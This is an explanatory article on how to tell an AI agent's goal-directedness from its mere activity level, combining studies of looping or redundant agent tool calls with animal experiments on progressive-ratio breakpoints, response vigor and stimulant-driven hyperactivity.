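# Behavioral tests that tell goal-directedness from activity level in AI agents

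## Why a busy agent may not be a goal-directed one

An AI agent is a program that works through a task one action at a time, with a language model choosing the actions. Some agents take hundreds of actions on a single task. An agent may do this because it is goal-directed, meaning that it selects its actions, and keeps going, because they advance a particular goal. Or it may simply tend to keep acting. Its activity level, meaning how much it does whether or not any of it helps, would then be high for reasons that have little to do with the goal. Behavioral neuroscientists face the same problem with animals, since a drug can make a rat press a lever more often without increasing its pursuit of food. They have built experiments to distinguish goal-directedness from activity level.

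Two agents might each be asked to find and repair a software fault that makes an online shop reject some valid vouchers. Each reaches its limit of 200 tool calls (single actions, such as opening a file or running a test) without fixing the fault. The first agent has read the files that handle vouchers, run tests that ruled out four possible causes, and written half of a repair. The second has opened one file about sixty times and repeatedly rerun the same failing test with nothing changed in between. Counting the calls or checking whether the vouchers work would not distinguish the two agents.

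### What an agent is made of

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Because it can only produce text, it acts by writing a request in a fixed format, called a tool call, for instance to search the web for a phrase. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The harness also supplies the model's tools and memory and sets the limits and stopping rules. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer or the harness ends the run.

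Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the model and the harness together. The guide also separates the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the world at the end. When a flight-booking agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Counts of tool calls and tokens come from the transcript.

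The harness alone can make an agent busy. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports a search through 6,549 agent projects for loops that could run forever. The search found 68 such failures, and in all of them the software put no firm limit on the repeated step. One NVIDIA assistant program calls the model inside an unbounded loop, which continues or stops depending on whether the model returns tool calls or usable text. A long transcript from such a program may reflect the missing limit more than anything about the model.

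### How much of the activity is idle

The second voucher agent is invented, but real transcripts come close to it. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined runs of two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a set of questions that require many steps of searching, reading and calculating. In one run, only 5 of the 20 calls advanced the task. The results of six steps included a link to a World Bank table that could have advanced it, but the agent never opened the link and reached the 20-call limit without an answer. Across 221 runs, a separate language model acting as judge marked 68.0% of calls as removable, meaning they could be deleted or merged with a neighboring call without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer.

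That figure measures how much activity turned out to be removable in hindsight, not how much had no goal behind it. Someone who finds their keys in the fourth pocket could have skipped the first three, but searching those was still looking for keys. Ye and colleagues note that rewarding only a correct final answer in training makes extra exploration rational. An agent trained that way has little reason to limit its calls, so some of its surplus calls may serve the goal.

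Exact repetition is harder to explain as pursuit of a goal. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same observation as before, so the agent learns nothing from it. In 69.8% of tasks on the CodeGym test set, the small model Qwen3-8B proposed a call it had already made. When the experimenters added a blocker that refused the repeat and returned the earlier result, the figure was 71.3%. Preventing repeated calls from having any effect did not reduce the share of tasks in which the model proposed them.

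Repetition alone does not show that an agent lacks a goal. An agent may have good reason to check every ten minutes whether a long job has finished. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, describes wasteful tool use as "activity without meaningful progress" and identifies duplicate steps mainly by weak progress rather than by repetition alone. It suggests that agents repeat a check because they often lack the evidence to decide whether the last call resolved their uncertainty. A forgetful agent with a firm goal could leave much the same transcript as an agent with hardly any goal.

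### Direction and energy in animal motivation

Neuroscientists divide motivation into a directional component, which is what behavior is aimed at, such as getting food or avoiding a shock, and an activational component, which is how much energy goes into the behavior. Activation shows in the behavior's speed and vigor and in how much effort an animal will exert. Salamone and Correa (2024), in *The Neurobiology of Activational Aspects of Motivation*, argue that an intervention can change one aspect of motivation without changing another. Hailwood, Heath and colleagues (2018), in *Validation and optimisation of a touchscreen progressive ratio test of motivation*, describe activation as what lets animals overcome the effort and obstacles between them and a goal. They measured it by the breakpoint, the last work requirement a rat completes before it gives up. The psychologist Andrew Elliot (2023)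 makes a similar distinction for people in *Energization and Direction Are Both Essential Parts of Motivation*, writing that energy without direction can produce aimless behavior.

In ordinary life, the two components usually rise together. A hungry rat chooses food over other things and also moves more. Salamone and Correa list wheel running and even excessive drinking among the effects of food restriction and similar conditions. The extra drinking does nothing to relieve hunger. When experimenters give a food-restricted rat small pellets on a fixed schedule, it can become as active as a rat on amphetamine.

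In *Cost, Benefit, Tonic, Phasic*, Niv (2007) offers a cost-benefit explanation. At every moment, an animal chooses which action to take and how fast to take it. Its choice of action depends on what each action is likely to bring and how much effort it takes. Its choice of speed depends on the value of time, because a slow action delays every later reward. With each second of delay, the animal loses the average net reward it would otherwise have earned in that second. Hunger makes food worth more, which draws the animal toward actions that bring food. It also raises the average reward rate, so the animal loses more with each second of delay, whatever it is doing.

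A simple model illustrates the second effect. Suppose an action that lasts τ seconds takes c/τ in effort, so faster actions take more effort, and each second loses R in reward. The sum of effort and lost reward is c/τ + Rτ, which is lowest when τ = √(c/R). If hunger quadruples R, the best duration halves. The effort constant c can differ between actions, but R is the same for all of them, so they should all speed up when R rises.

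Niv's simulated rat can press a lever for a 20% chance of cheese, pull a chain for a 20% chance of water, or groom itself. When it becomes hungry, it chooses the lever more often and the other two actions less, but it performs those two faster than before. The simulation shows only how an efficient animal would behave, not whether real drugs and real hunger work through the same mechanism. But it gives a reason why activity is a fair clue to motivation under natural conditions and a poor one when something can change the animal's pace alone. Niv proposes that the background level of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, signals how much reward an animal misses by being slow. If so, the model predicts that a drug that raises this level would speed up everything the animal does, even if food became no more valuable to it.

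### Four things that one count mixes

The number of actions an AI agent takes depends on at least four things: its goal-directedness, its activity level, its capability (what it can achieve when it makes full use of its abilities), and its persistence (whether it keeps working toward a goal as effort, delays or failures accumulate). Each can change while the others stay the same. Salamone and Correa, like many neuroscientists, treat persistence as part of activation. For AI agents it should be treated separately from activity level, because an agent can open the same file sixty times without persisting toward any goal.

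Activity level is easier to change than an agent's goal, abilities or persistence. In Ye and colleagues' study, one trained model answered the same GAIA question correctly with 3 calls when prompted to be economical and with 7 when the prompt allowed extra checking. The difference is much larger when the best action is to wait. Suppose an agent has to copy a database to a new server, which takes five hours, and any interference would corrupt the copy. The agent should make two calls, one to start the copy and one to set a timer, and then do nothing until the timer goes off. If the copy instead stalls every few minutes and needs restarting, the same agent may need a hundred calls, with no change in its goal, abilities or persistence.

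Suppose two equally able agents try to make a program run faster. Each makes forty edits and retries a failed speed-up three times before dropping it. One edits the parts that measurements show to be slow. The other uses most of its edits to rename variables and tidy comments, which doesn't affect the program's speed. The agents are equally active and equally persistent when a speed-up fails, and they differ only in how goal-directed they are toward making the program faster.

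Two agents can differ in capability while being equally goal-directed and equally active. For example, two agents may look for a fault in code written in an unusual programming language that only one of them can read. Both choose every step to find the fault, and both make the same number of calls and reach the same number of dead ends. The agent that can't read the language fails, but its failure is not evidence of a weaker goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) identify this as a basic difficulty for behavioral tests, because consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than a lack of goal-directed behavior.

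More persistence is not always better. Two equally able agents might each get the same list of ten repairs and fifty calls. One uses thirty calls on a difficult repair, while the other moves on to the rest of the list after five. Both use all fifty calls working on the list, but which one gets more done depends on the repairs.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate a block's height from as many noisy measurements as they liked, and treated the number of measurements as one sign of goal-directedness. Each further measurement improves the estimate a little less, so an agent that keeps measuring would seem to care about precision. But language models that have to repeat an output can get stuck repeating it, and some of the weaker ones did. Everitt and colleagues therefore reported the median number of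 measurements, which is less affected than the mean by a few very long runs. They acknowledged that the test cannot separate habitual from deliberate behavior.

### Three meanings of goal-directedness

The term also has narrower technical senses, and a result that holds for one may not hold for another. In research on animal learning, *Hierarchical Action Control* defines an action as goal-directed if it changes both when its causal link to an outcome changes and when the value of that outcome changes. In evaluating language models, Everitt and colleagues use the word for the degree to which a model applies its capabilities to the goal it was given. In formal theory, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define it as how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

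The formal measure and the standard from animal learning can disagree about the same agent. An agent that reruns the tests after every edit out of habit would score high on the formal measure as long as testing is the right thing to do, because its choices fit the goal of working software very well. But if the tests broke and always reported success, the agent would keep running them, and by the animal-learning standard that action would not be goal-directed.

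A test for goal-directedness needs an observation that would differ between an agent that pursues a goal and one that merely acts a lot. The total number of calls can't distinguish them, since either agent can make 200, but their behavior after the problem is fixed might. Suppose a colleague repairs the voucher fault after call 100 without telling either agent. The first agent's next test passes, and if it was working toward valid vouchers, it now has a reason to report the result and stop. If the second agent is only inclined to keep acting, a passing test should make little difference, and it should go on reopening the file it has already opened 60 times.

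## Progressive-ratio experiments and the breakpoint

To measure how strongly an animal pursues a reward, researchers often increase the number of responses required for each successive reward until the animal stops responding. This is called a progressive-ratio schedule. Hodos (1961), in *Progressive ratio as a measure of reward strength*, trained four rats to press a lever on such a schedule, raising the requirement by the same number of presses each time, and varied the concentration and volume of the reward. The last requirement a rat completed, now known as its breakpoint, depended on the reward and on how deprived the rat was.

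### The procedure step by step

Olarte-Sánchez, Valencia-Torres and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative analysis of performance on a progressive-ratio schedule*, used a typical modern version with 24 rats. They restricted the rats' food until the animals weighed 80% of their normal weight, then taught them to press a lever for a small drink, sugar solution for half the rats and corn oil for the other half. For three days every press earned a drink, and for three more days every fifth press did. After that, the number of presses required for each drink rose during each daily 40-minute session. A rat counted as having stopped after five minutes without a press, and its breakpoint was the last requirement it had completed.

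The requirement for the nth reward was 5 × e^(0.2n) − 5 presses, rounded to the nearest whole number. For the fifth reward, the formula gives 8.59, so the rat had to press nine times. The first ten requirements were 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 15, 20, 25 and 32 presses. Later requirements grew by a little over a fifth at each step, and the twentieth reward took 268 presses.

Under this formula, large breakpoints take a great many presses to reach. Ihara, Shikano and colleagues (2024), in *A reinforcement learning model with choice traces for a progressive ratio schedule*, used the same requirements with mice, whose breakpoints ranged from 20 to 402. A mouse with a breakpoint of 20 has earned 8 pellets for 69 presses, while a mouse with a breakpoint of 402 has earned 22 pellets for 2,108. The highest requirements are also far apart, so a mouse that stops two presses short of completing the 402-press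 requirement has a breakpoint of 328, the previous requirement.

### Hunger and the quality of the reward

Hungry animals usually work to a higher breakpoint. When Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues let their rats eat freely between sessions, breakpoints fell for both sugar and oil. The change in feeding accounted for 52% of the variation in breakpoints not explained by the other factors in the analysis. The rats were always tested hungry first, so some of the fall could reflect the passage of time, but many earlier experiments had found the same effect of hunger.

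The effect of reward quality was less clear. In hungry rats, the average breakpoint was 163 presses for sugar and 174 for corn oil, a difference well within the variation between animals. Yet the same laboratory found higher breakpoints for oil in an earlier experiment with these two rewards. With only a dozen rats in each group, a real difference in how much the animals value two rewards may not show up in their breakpoints.

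### What else moves the breakpoint

The size of the steps affects how full and tired an animal is when it reaches a given requirement. If the requirement rises by five presses each time, a rat that reaches a requirement of 100 has already pressed 950 times and earned 19 rewards. On the exponential schedule, a rat that reaches a requirement of 95 has pressed only 355 times and earned 14 rewards. Breakpoints from the two schedules are therefore hard to compare directly. Comparing the effect of a treatment may be safer, because Hailwood and colleagues found that their interventions had largely the same effects on rats under two very different schedules.

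Researchers can check separately whether animals stop pressing because they are full. *Altered Risk-Based Decision Making following Adolescent Alcohol Use* describes a progressive-ratio test with rewards of one, two or four pellets. Right after each session, the rats had 15 minutes in which every press earned food. They pressed at about the same rate whatever the earlier reward size, so the larger rewards had probably not left them too full to work.

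Laboratories also use different rules to decide when an animal has stopped. In *Clozapine N-oxide, compound 21, and JHU37160 do not influence effortful reward-seeking behavior*, a mouse that worked by licking a spout had stopped once it went a minute without a lick. In *Deep Brain Stimulation Reveals a Dissociation of Consummatory and Motivated Behaviour*, the session ended when a rat failed to earn a reward within 30 minutes of the last one. These rules can give different breakpoints for the same behavior. For example, a rat that must press 603 times for its next reward, and presses steadily once every four seconds, needs about 40 minutes. It never pauses long enough to have stopped under the first rule, but it runs out of time under the second. A drug that only doubled its pressing speed would let it finish in about 20 minutes and so raise its breakpoint under the second rule.

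A time limit on the whole session creates a similar problem. Jackson, Lightman and Robinson (2024), in *Characterisation of behaviours relevant to apathy syndrome in the aged male rat*, stopped every session after 60 minutes, when some of the hungry rats were still working. The sessions of those rats are censored, meaning that the limit ended them before the rats stopped on their own, so their breakpoints are unknown. Jackson and colleagues analyzed the last completed requirement separately from true breakpoints. Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues treated it as the breakpoint, which combines rats that gave up with rats that ran out of time, and among those that ran out of time, faster rats complete higher requirements.

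An animal's first breakpoint may also partly reflect how familiar it is with the task. Ihara and colleagues used only sessions from the third day onward, when each mouse's results had settled to within 15%. Jackson and colleagues ran a related test in which rats could press 16 times for a pellet or eat ordinary food without pressing. The old rats earned more pellets in later sessions than in the first, although each pellet still took 16 presses.

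The animal's physical abilities also affect the result. Pressing a lever is quick and easy, so a large requirement mostly takes a long time. Porter and Hillman (2019), in *A Novel Weight Lifting Task for Investigating Effort and Persistence in Rats*, point out that this mixes the effect of effort with the effect of waiting. In their task, a rat pulls a rope 30 cm to earn sugar water, and the experimenters add 45 grams to the rope after every ten successful pulls. Each reward always takes one pull, but the pull gets harder. They still needed a rule for deciding when a rat had quit. They first used one minute without an attempt, found that this was too short, and changed it to two.

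The breakpoint also depends on what else the animal could be doing. *A Common Stay-on-Goal Mechanism in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* reports that rats had lower breakpoints when another reward was available during the session, even without any change to the original reward.

A drug can also make an animal press more without making the reward more attractive. The breakpoint rises with the dose of cocaine, which is the usual reason for treating it as a measure of how much rats want the drug. Tsibulsky and Norman (2022), in *The progressive ratio and fixed ratio 1 schedules of cocaine self-administration*, offer another explanation, that cocaine itself induces lever pressing whenever its level in the body lies between two thresholds. If they are right, the number of presses may depend on how long the drug stays in that range rather than on how much the rat wants another injection.

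Researchers use two simple checks for general arousal. One is to measure movement in a separate test, and *The Alpha-1 Adrenergic Receptor Antagonist Prazosin Reduces Binge-Like Eating in Rats* reports such a test. The other is to provide a second lever that never earns anything and count presses on it, called inactive responses, as a measure of undirected activity. In an average session, the mice that Ihara and colleagues studied pressed the working lever 885 times and the useless one 41 times, so most of their pressing was directed.

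### Reward value and pressing speed

The breakpoint comes from one moment in a session that may last an hour. Two rats can reach the same breakpoint even if one presses quickly and stops abruptly while the other slows down from the start. Hailwood and colleagues therefore also measured each rat's peak response rate and how fast that rate declined. They took the peak as a sign of initial motor output and the decline as a sign of how well the reward kept the rat pressing.

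In 2012, the psychologists Bradshaw and Killeen proposed a model that makes a similar separation for the whole session. Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues fitted it to each of their rats. If Tᵢ is the total time a rat takes to earn reward i, and Nᵢ is the number of presses required, the model consists of three equations:

pauseᵢ = T₀ + k × Tᵢ₋₁

running rateᵢ = 1 / [δ × (1 + Tᵢ₋₁ / a)]

overall rateᵢ = Nᵢ / Tᵢ

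The first equation gives the pause before the rat starts pressing again. The pause has a minimum length, T₀, and grows with the time the previous reward took. The second equation gives the rat's pressing speed once it has started, where δ is the shortest time in which the rat can press and a is how long one reward keeps the rat active. Bradshaw and Killeen treat a as a measure of the reward's value and δ as a measure of physical limits. The third equation counts the pause as well as the pressing.

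When the last reward took almost no time, the rat presses at close to its top speed, 1/δ. When the last reward took a seconds, it presses at half that speed. For hungry rats working for sugar, the average estimates were 0.21 seconds for δ and 23.4 seconds for a. Putting these into the second equation shows how the model distinguishes a more valuable reward from a faster rat:

| Time the previous reward took | Average values | a doubled | δ halved |
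|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 4.4 presses per second | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| 160 seconds | 0.61 presses per second | 1.08 | 1.22 |

Early in the session, only the change in δ makes much difference, but later the two changes have almost the same effect. The breakpoint is measured late in the session, when it is hardest to tell a more valuable reward from a faster rat.

In the model, a long wait for one reward makes the rat pause longer and press more slowly for the next, which makes the next wait longer still. With the average values for sugar and a first reward that takes two seconds, the reward that requires 32 presses takes about 27 seconds to earn, the one that requires 95 takes 160 seconds, and the one that requires 145 takes nine minutes. Pressing dies away at around the requirement where the real rats stopped, even though the model contains no separate decision to quit.

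Several results support this reading of the two parameters. When the rats could eat freely, *a* fell and the pausing parameters changed, but δ did not. Rickard, Body and colleagues (2009), in *Effect of reinforcer magnitude on performance maintained by progressive-ratio schedules*, gave 15 rats different volumes of sugar solution, and in a later analysis of their data, *a* rose with the volume. Some sedative drugs, by contrast, increase δ.

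Fitting the model can also reveal differences that don't show up in the breakpoint. Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues found similar breakpoints for sugar and corn oil, but estimated the parameter *a* at 23.4 seconds for sugar and 70.2 seconds for oil. The rats also paused longer after the oil, perhaps to clean it off their faces, and these pauses may have kept the oil's greater value from showing in the breakpoint. When the rats received THC, the main active ingredient of cannabis, *a* for sugar rose to about 30 seconds at the two higher doses, while the breakpoint did not change significantly. THC had no such effect with oil or food pellets, so the sugar result needs to be replicated before we can have much confidence in it.

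Even a good estimate of *a* does not fully separate the pursuit of a goal from activity. The model separates activation from physical speed better than it separates activation from direction. The first principle in *Theory of reinforcement schedules (2023)*, a review of the theory behind the model, is that rewards increase an animal's activity, and *a* measures how long that increase lasts. A drug that kept a rat active for longer after each reward could raise *a* even if the rat did not value the reward any more than before.

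### What the animal does between rewards

Ihara and colleagues modeled which action a mouse chose rather than how fast it pressed a lever. Their mice could press the working lever, press the useless lever, or look into the food tray. An average session included 183 looks into the tray while it was still empty because the mouse had not yet finished the required presses. The breakpoint does not include these looks.

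Their model uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its choices according to the rewards they bring. The model gives each action a value and, after the mouse takes that action, moves the value a small step toward the result, which is 1 for a pellet and 0 for nothing. The gap between the result and the old value is the prediction error. The model also keeps a choice trace for each action, a running record of how often the mouse has chosen it lately. A higher value makes an action more likely, while the trace can make the mouse either more or less likely to repeat it.

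This model fit the mice's behavior clearly better than two models without choice traces. Its estimated learning rate was below 0.001, so the values barely changed during a session. The mice seem to have mostly kept to preferences from their earlier training. Based on the traces, they avoided checking the tray twice in a row, but there was little sign that pressing the lever made another press more likely. A high starting value for the lever explained most of their persistence.

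In the model, the value of checking the tray slowly fell, so an empty tray should have become less disappointing and caused smaller dips in dopamine. Ihara and colleagues measured dopamine in eight mice and found that the dips after empty checks did shrink over the session. The model also predicted growing dopamine surges after pellets, but the measured increase was not statistically significant. In another experiment, a low dose of methamphetamine made mice check the tray more often without changing their breakpoints.

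Ihara and colleagues took the length of each simulated session from a real mouse, so their model does not explain why a mouse stops. Chen, Breitborde and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Motivation with the Progressive Ratio Task*, modeled the decision to quit directly, using data from people. Participants repeatedly picked the larger of two numbers. They could earn 50 cents for 6 correct answers, then another 50 cents for 12, and so on up to 500 correct answers. They could quit at any point and move on to a series of 25-cent rewards, and then to a series of 10-cent rewards.

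For each set of questions, the model gives the probability that a person quits before starting it as 1 / (1 + e^(−Z)). Z is a weighted sum of the reward, the logarithm of the number of answers required, the logarithm of the time already spent, and some combinations of these. Each person has their own weights, but nobody could quit more than three times, which is too little data to estimate the weights from one person alone. The model is therefore hierarchical, meaning it assumes that people in the same group have similar weights and uses the whole group's data to improve each person's estimates.

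The data came from 41 people with schizophrenia, 37 people without it, and 40 close relatives of people with schizophrenia. The people with schizophrenia had lower average breakpoints, but Chen and colleagues found that their willingness to work for money depended on how long they had been working. They were willing to do a lot of work early on but later quit when each cent required far fewer answers. People without schizophrenia tended to quit when each cent required two to three answers, however long they had been working. By the model's estimate, after about 24 minutes people with schizophrenia were likely to quit when a 10-cent reward required 2 to 5 answers, compared with 20 to 33 for people without schizophrenia.

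Two people could therefore have the same breakpoint for different reasons, one because each reward took too much work and the other because the task had gone on too long. However, the 10-cent rewards always came last, so long working times and small rewards tended to occur together, which weakens the evidence for the second explanation. At average answering speeds, a participant would reach the last 50-cent set in under ten minutes, so the model's estimates for 50-cent rewards after 24 minutes describe a situation that few participants can have faced.

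Changing the task can also provide more information than a single breakpoint. In *A Progressive Ratio Task with Costly Resets Reveals Adaptive Effort-Delay Trade-Offs*, Rivera, Guerrero Leon and colleagues (2025) gave rats a second lever that returned the requirement to its lowest value but started a delay during which they could not press either lever. The rats had to decide repeatedly whether the next reward was worth the effort, and each reset recorded one of those decisions. They used the reset lever adaptively.

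### Why a better reward can speed up everything

An animal may slow down during a progressive-ratio session without wanting the reward any less. In Niv's theory of response vigor, the best time to spend on a press is √(c/R), where c is the effort constant and R is the average net reward lost with each second of delay. Rewards come further apart as the session continues, so R falls and an efficient rat should press more slowly. Niv's simulated rats did respond more slowly when each reward required more presses, and faster when the reward was larger.

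The same simple model gives a point at which the rat should stop. At the best speed, the effort of each press subtracts √(cR) from the rat's net gain, and the lost time subtracts the same amount. N presses therefore subtract 2N√(cR), so a reward worth V justifies the work only while N is less than V / (2√(cR)). At the point of quitting, R is what the rat could gain per second by doing something else.

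This limit rises when hunger makes food more valuable. It falls when pressing takes more effort or when the rat has a better alternative, which fits the lower breakpoints of rats that had another reward available. The formula also implies that speed and breakpoint can move in opposite directions. If only R rose, the rat would press faster but stop at a lower requirement, because its time would seem too valuable to spend on a pellet that takes so many presses. In a session with a short time limit, the same rat might still reach a higher requirement than before because it pressed faster.

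R is the same for every action, so a rise in R should also speed up presses on the useless lever and checks of the food tray. Faster pressing therefore does not show that a rat wants food more. The rat's choices are better evidence, because hunger gives it a new reason to prefer food to water, while a rise in R for some other reason does not.

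## Animal experiments that separate goal pursuit from hyperactivity

On a progressive-ratio schedule, every extra press counts toward the next reward, so a drug that makes a mouse faster at everything can raise its breakpoint. Bailey, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *A Novel Strategy for Dissecting Goal-Directed Action and Arousal Components*, give the example of mice with a genetic change that keeps their dopamine high. These mice press more for food and reach higher breakpoints, but they also move around more than normal mice in an unfamiliar place, so breakpoints alone can't show whether they want food more or are just restless. Bailey and colleagues paired the progressive ratio with a second task in which restless pressing earns nothing.

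### Many short presses or one long press

In the progressive hold-down task, a mouse earns each drop of evaporated milk with a single press, but it has to hold the lever down for longer each time. If it lets go too early, the timer returns to zero and the mouse must start the hold again. The required time for reward t is

2.0 × 1.13^(t−1) seconds

The first reward therefore requires a hold of 2 seconds, the tenth 6.0 seconds and the twentieth 20.4 seconds. A mouse that never let go early could earn 20 rewards with less than three minutes of holding in total. Sessions could last two hours, so mice rarely run out of time, and the main difficulty is holding the lever long enough.

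A mouse that wants milk more should do better at both tasks, because it should be willing to press more times and hold for longer. A mouse that is only more active should press more on the progressive ratio task but do no better at holding, and perhaps worse, because each short press is a failed attempt. A treatment that slows movement could do the opposite, lowering the breakpoint while making long holds easier.

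An untrained mouse might fail to hold a lever down only because it lacks the skill. The mice therefore trained first with hold times that varied at random, with the average rising from half a second to ten seconds. Testing began once every mouse had earned 40 rewards a day for five days in a row at the ten-second average.

### Hunger and sweeter rewards

Before testing a drug, Bailey and colleagues checked that the new task responds to ordinary changes in motivation. They tested 12 mice at 85% of their normal weight and again when the mice could eat freely. They separated presses shorter than two seconds, which were too short to earn a reward, from longer ones. They used the number of shorter presses to measure hyperactivity and the average length of the longer ones to measure goal-directed behavior.

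Hungry mice earned more rewards and held the lever for longer. They also made somewhat more short presses, which could not earn a reward, and this fits the general increase in activity that food restriction causes. Sweeter rewards, by contrast, mainly changed the behavior that could earn them. When the reward was sugar solution at 5%, 10%, 20% or 40%, the mice held for longer and earned more at higher concentrations, but the number of short presses did not change significantly.

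### What methamphetamine changed

Bailey and colleagues then gave mice methamphetamine, a stimulant, at a dose known to make them hyperactive. Eight mice worked on a progressive ratio, first after dummy injections and then after the drug. On the drug they pressed more, earned more milk rewards and kept working longer, and they collected their rewards as reliably as before. From these results alone, one could easily conclude that the drug had made milk more attractive.

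The animals earned more rewards on the drug, but their average press also shortened from 0.72 to 0.53 seconds. Sessions on the drug lasted the full two hours on average, so they are censored, meaning that the time limit ended them before the animals stopped on their own. Faster pressing alone could therefore explain the extra rewards.

Another 13 mice did the hold-down task, with a useless lever present as well. The averages for each condition were:

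| | Dummy injection | Methamphetamine |
|---|---|---|
| Presses per minute | 1.18 | 2.10 |
| Failed presses | 31 | 167 |
| Session length | 63 minutes | 113 minutes |
| Sessions that reached the two-hour limit | 11% | 75% |
| Presses on the useless lever | 11 | 35 |
| Correlation between presses and rewards | 0.585 | −0.395 |

The mice pressed nearly twice as fast and kept pressing for nearly twice as long, but neither the number of rewards nor the average length of holds over two seconds changed significantly. Most of the extra presses were very short. At every hold requirement, including the easy ones at the start of the session, a smaller share of presses succeeded, so the mice took longer to earn even their first few rewards.

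The correlations compare different mice under the same condition. After dummy injections, the mice that pressed more also tended to earn more, as they would on a progressive ratio. On the drug, the mice that pressed more tended to earn slightly less. This second correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 13 mice. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.78 to 0.20, which is consistent with either no relationship or a harmful effect of extra pressing. In either case, pressing more was no longer a useful sign of earning more.

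Bailey and colleagues concluded that methamphetamine had increased arousal and had neither increased nor impaired goal-directed motivation.

### How secure the conclusion is

The experiment gives good reason not to interpret the extra pressing on the progressive ratio as a stronger desire for milk. It is weaker evidence that the drug left that desire unchanged. Bailey and colleagues tested only one dose, which they chose because it causes hyperactivity, and they note that other doses might affect motivation differently.

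A nonsignificant result also doesn't prove that nothing changed. With 13 mice, the test of rewards had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the average change was about 0.85 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. The schedule makes small effects even harder to see because each hold is 13% longer than the last. A mouse willing to hold the lever twice as long earns only five or six more rewards.

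The unchanged length of the long holds adds little evidence about the drug's effect, because it largely follows from how many rewards the mice earned. On this schedule, successful holds average about 8 seconds for a mouse that earns 20 rewards and about 12 seconds for one that earns 25.

The longer sessions are also difficult to interpret. A hold-down session ended early only if a mouse went 15 minutes without pressing the lever, even briefly. One stray touch would restart the 15 minutes, so a restless mouse could keep a session going without trying to earn anything. The dummy injections always came before the drug, so the mice had also had more practice by the drug days. Different mice did the two tasks, so the comparison shows how the drug affects groups, not whether any single mouse pressed more on one task without doing better on the other.

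A harder problem is that methamphetamine might make it difficult for the mice to hold still. If it also made milk more attractive, the two effects could cancel out. The mice would try more often, fail more often and end up with about the same number of rewards, which is what happened. Some evidence suggests that related drugs weaken restraint. *5-HT2C receptor perturbation has bidirectional influence over instrumental vigour and restraint* describes a task in which animals sometimes had to hold back an action to earn a reward. Amphetamine infused into the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation, made them more likely to act too soon, both early and late in the waiting period.

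Bailey and colleagues report that mice on the drug did not make more long failed attempts than before. If the mice had been trying harder to hold on and slipping, such attempts should have become more common. The extra failures were mostly presses of under two seconds, which look less like attempts at a long hold. This is the paper's best evidence against a hidden increase in desire, but it has two weaknesses. The graph that accompanies the claim about long attempts instead plots the number of trials between a mouse's first failed press on the working lever and its first press on the useless one. Also, a mouse that wanted the milk badly but lost control of its paw almost at once would produce very short presses too.

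### Inactive levers and movement sensors

Inactive responses, such as presses on the useless lever, offer a simpler check for hyperactivity, and researchers often report them with the breakpoint. *Increased sucrose consumption in mice gene-targeted for Vmat2 selectively in NeuroD6-positive neurons* compared 20 genetically altered mice with 20 normal ones that worked by poking their noses into holes. The altered mice averaged 664 active and 25 inactive pokes, and the normal mice 622 and 21. The breakpoints were also similar, at 146 and 140. These results didn't suggest a difference in motivation or undirected activity.

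In the methamphetamine experiment, an experimenter who checked only the useless lever might have found little sign of hyperactivity. Presses on that lever rose from 11 to 35, but a few mice made most of them, and the difference was not statistically significant. Failed presses on the working lever rose by 136, so most of the restless activity went to the lever that the mice had learned to use. These presses were too short to earn rewards in this experiment, but they would have earned them on a progressive ratio.

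Responses on the inactive lever aren't always aimless, either. Bailey and colleagues found that mice began to use the inactive lever more only after they had started to fail on the working one. They point out that animals generally vary their behavior when an action stops paying off. A hungry mouse that tries another lever after its usual one fails may be looking for food, so the timing of inactive-lever responses matters as well as their number.

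Movement sensors measure activity other than lever presses or nose pokes. McNamara, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Dopaminergic and behavioural changes in a loss‐of‐imprinting model of Cdkn1c*, used them with mice that had an extra copy of *Cdkn1c*, a gene that helps certain dopamine-producing neurons develop. On a progressive ratio for sugar solution, these mice had breakpoints 1.5 to 2 times as high as those of their normal littermates. They also poked faster, but two infrared beams across the box detected no difference in general movement. When every reward took one poke, they did not complete significantly more trials than their littermates.

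This pattern fits stronger pursuit of the reward better than general hyperactivity, because a rise in overall pace should have affected walking as well as poking. However, the control is limited, since two beams measure movement only roughly and can't detect a change that affects poking alone. The breakpoint also failed an important check, since it was about the same for 2% and 8% sugar solution. The mice had access to water for only two hours a day, so they may have been working partly to drink. Thirst can't fully explain the results, because breakpoints fell when calorie-free saccharin replaced the sugar, mainly among the altered mice.

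Plank, Canneva and colleagues (2018), in *Early Alterations in Operant Performance and Prominent Huntingtin Aggregation*, compared six normal rats with six carrying the mutation that causes Huntington's disease, a brain disorder that can weaken self-control. The rats with the mutation reached higher breakpoints at 3, 6 and 12 months of age. But they also made more perseverative presses, meaning presses after a pellet had arrived and before they had picked it up. Those presses did not count toward the next pellet, so an animal working only to get food should stop pressing and eat.

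The rats with the mutation had a higher breakpoint but did not earn significantly more pellets, perhaps because of the schedule. The required number of presses doubled after every three pellets, from 2 to 4 to 8 and so on, so a rat could double its breakpoint by earning three more pellets. With six rats in each group, a difference of a few pellets would be easy to miss.

Plank and colleagues suggested that the higher breakpoints could reflect a "lack of output control" rather than greater motivation, and they tested this with a waiting task. A rat had to press once, wait at least 15 seconds and press again to earn a pellet. Pressing too soon restarted the wait. At six months, the two groups had done equally well on this task before the progressive-ratio sessions, which rewarded rapid pressing. On the night after those sessions, the normal rats adjusted to waiting again, but the rats with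 the mutation had trouble stopping the rapid presses. They made many more of them than the normal rats and earned fewer pellets per press.

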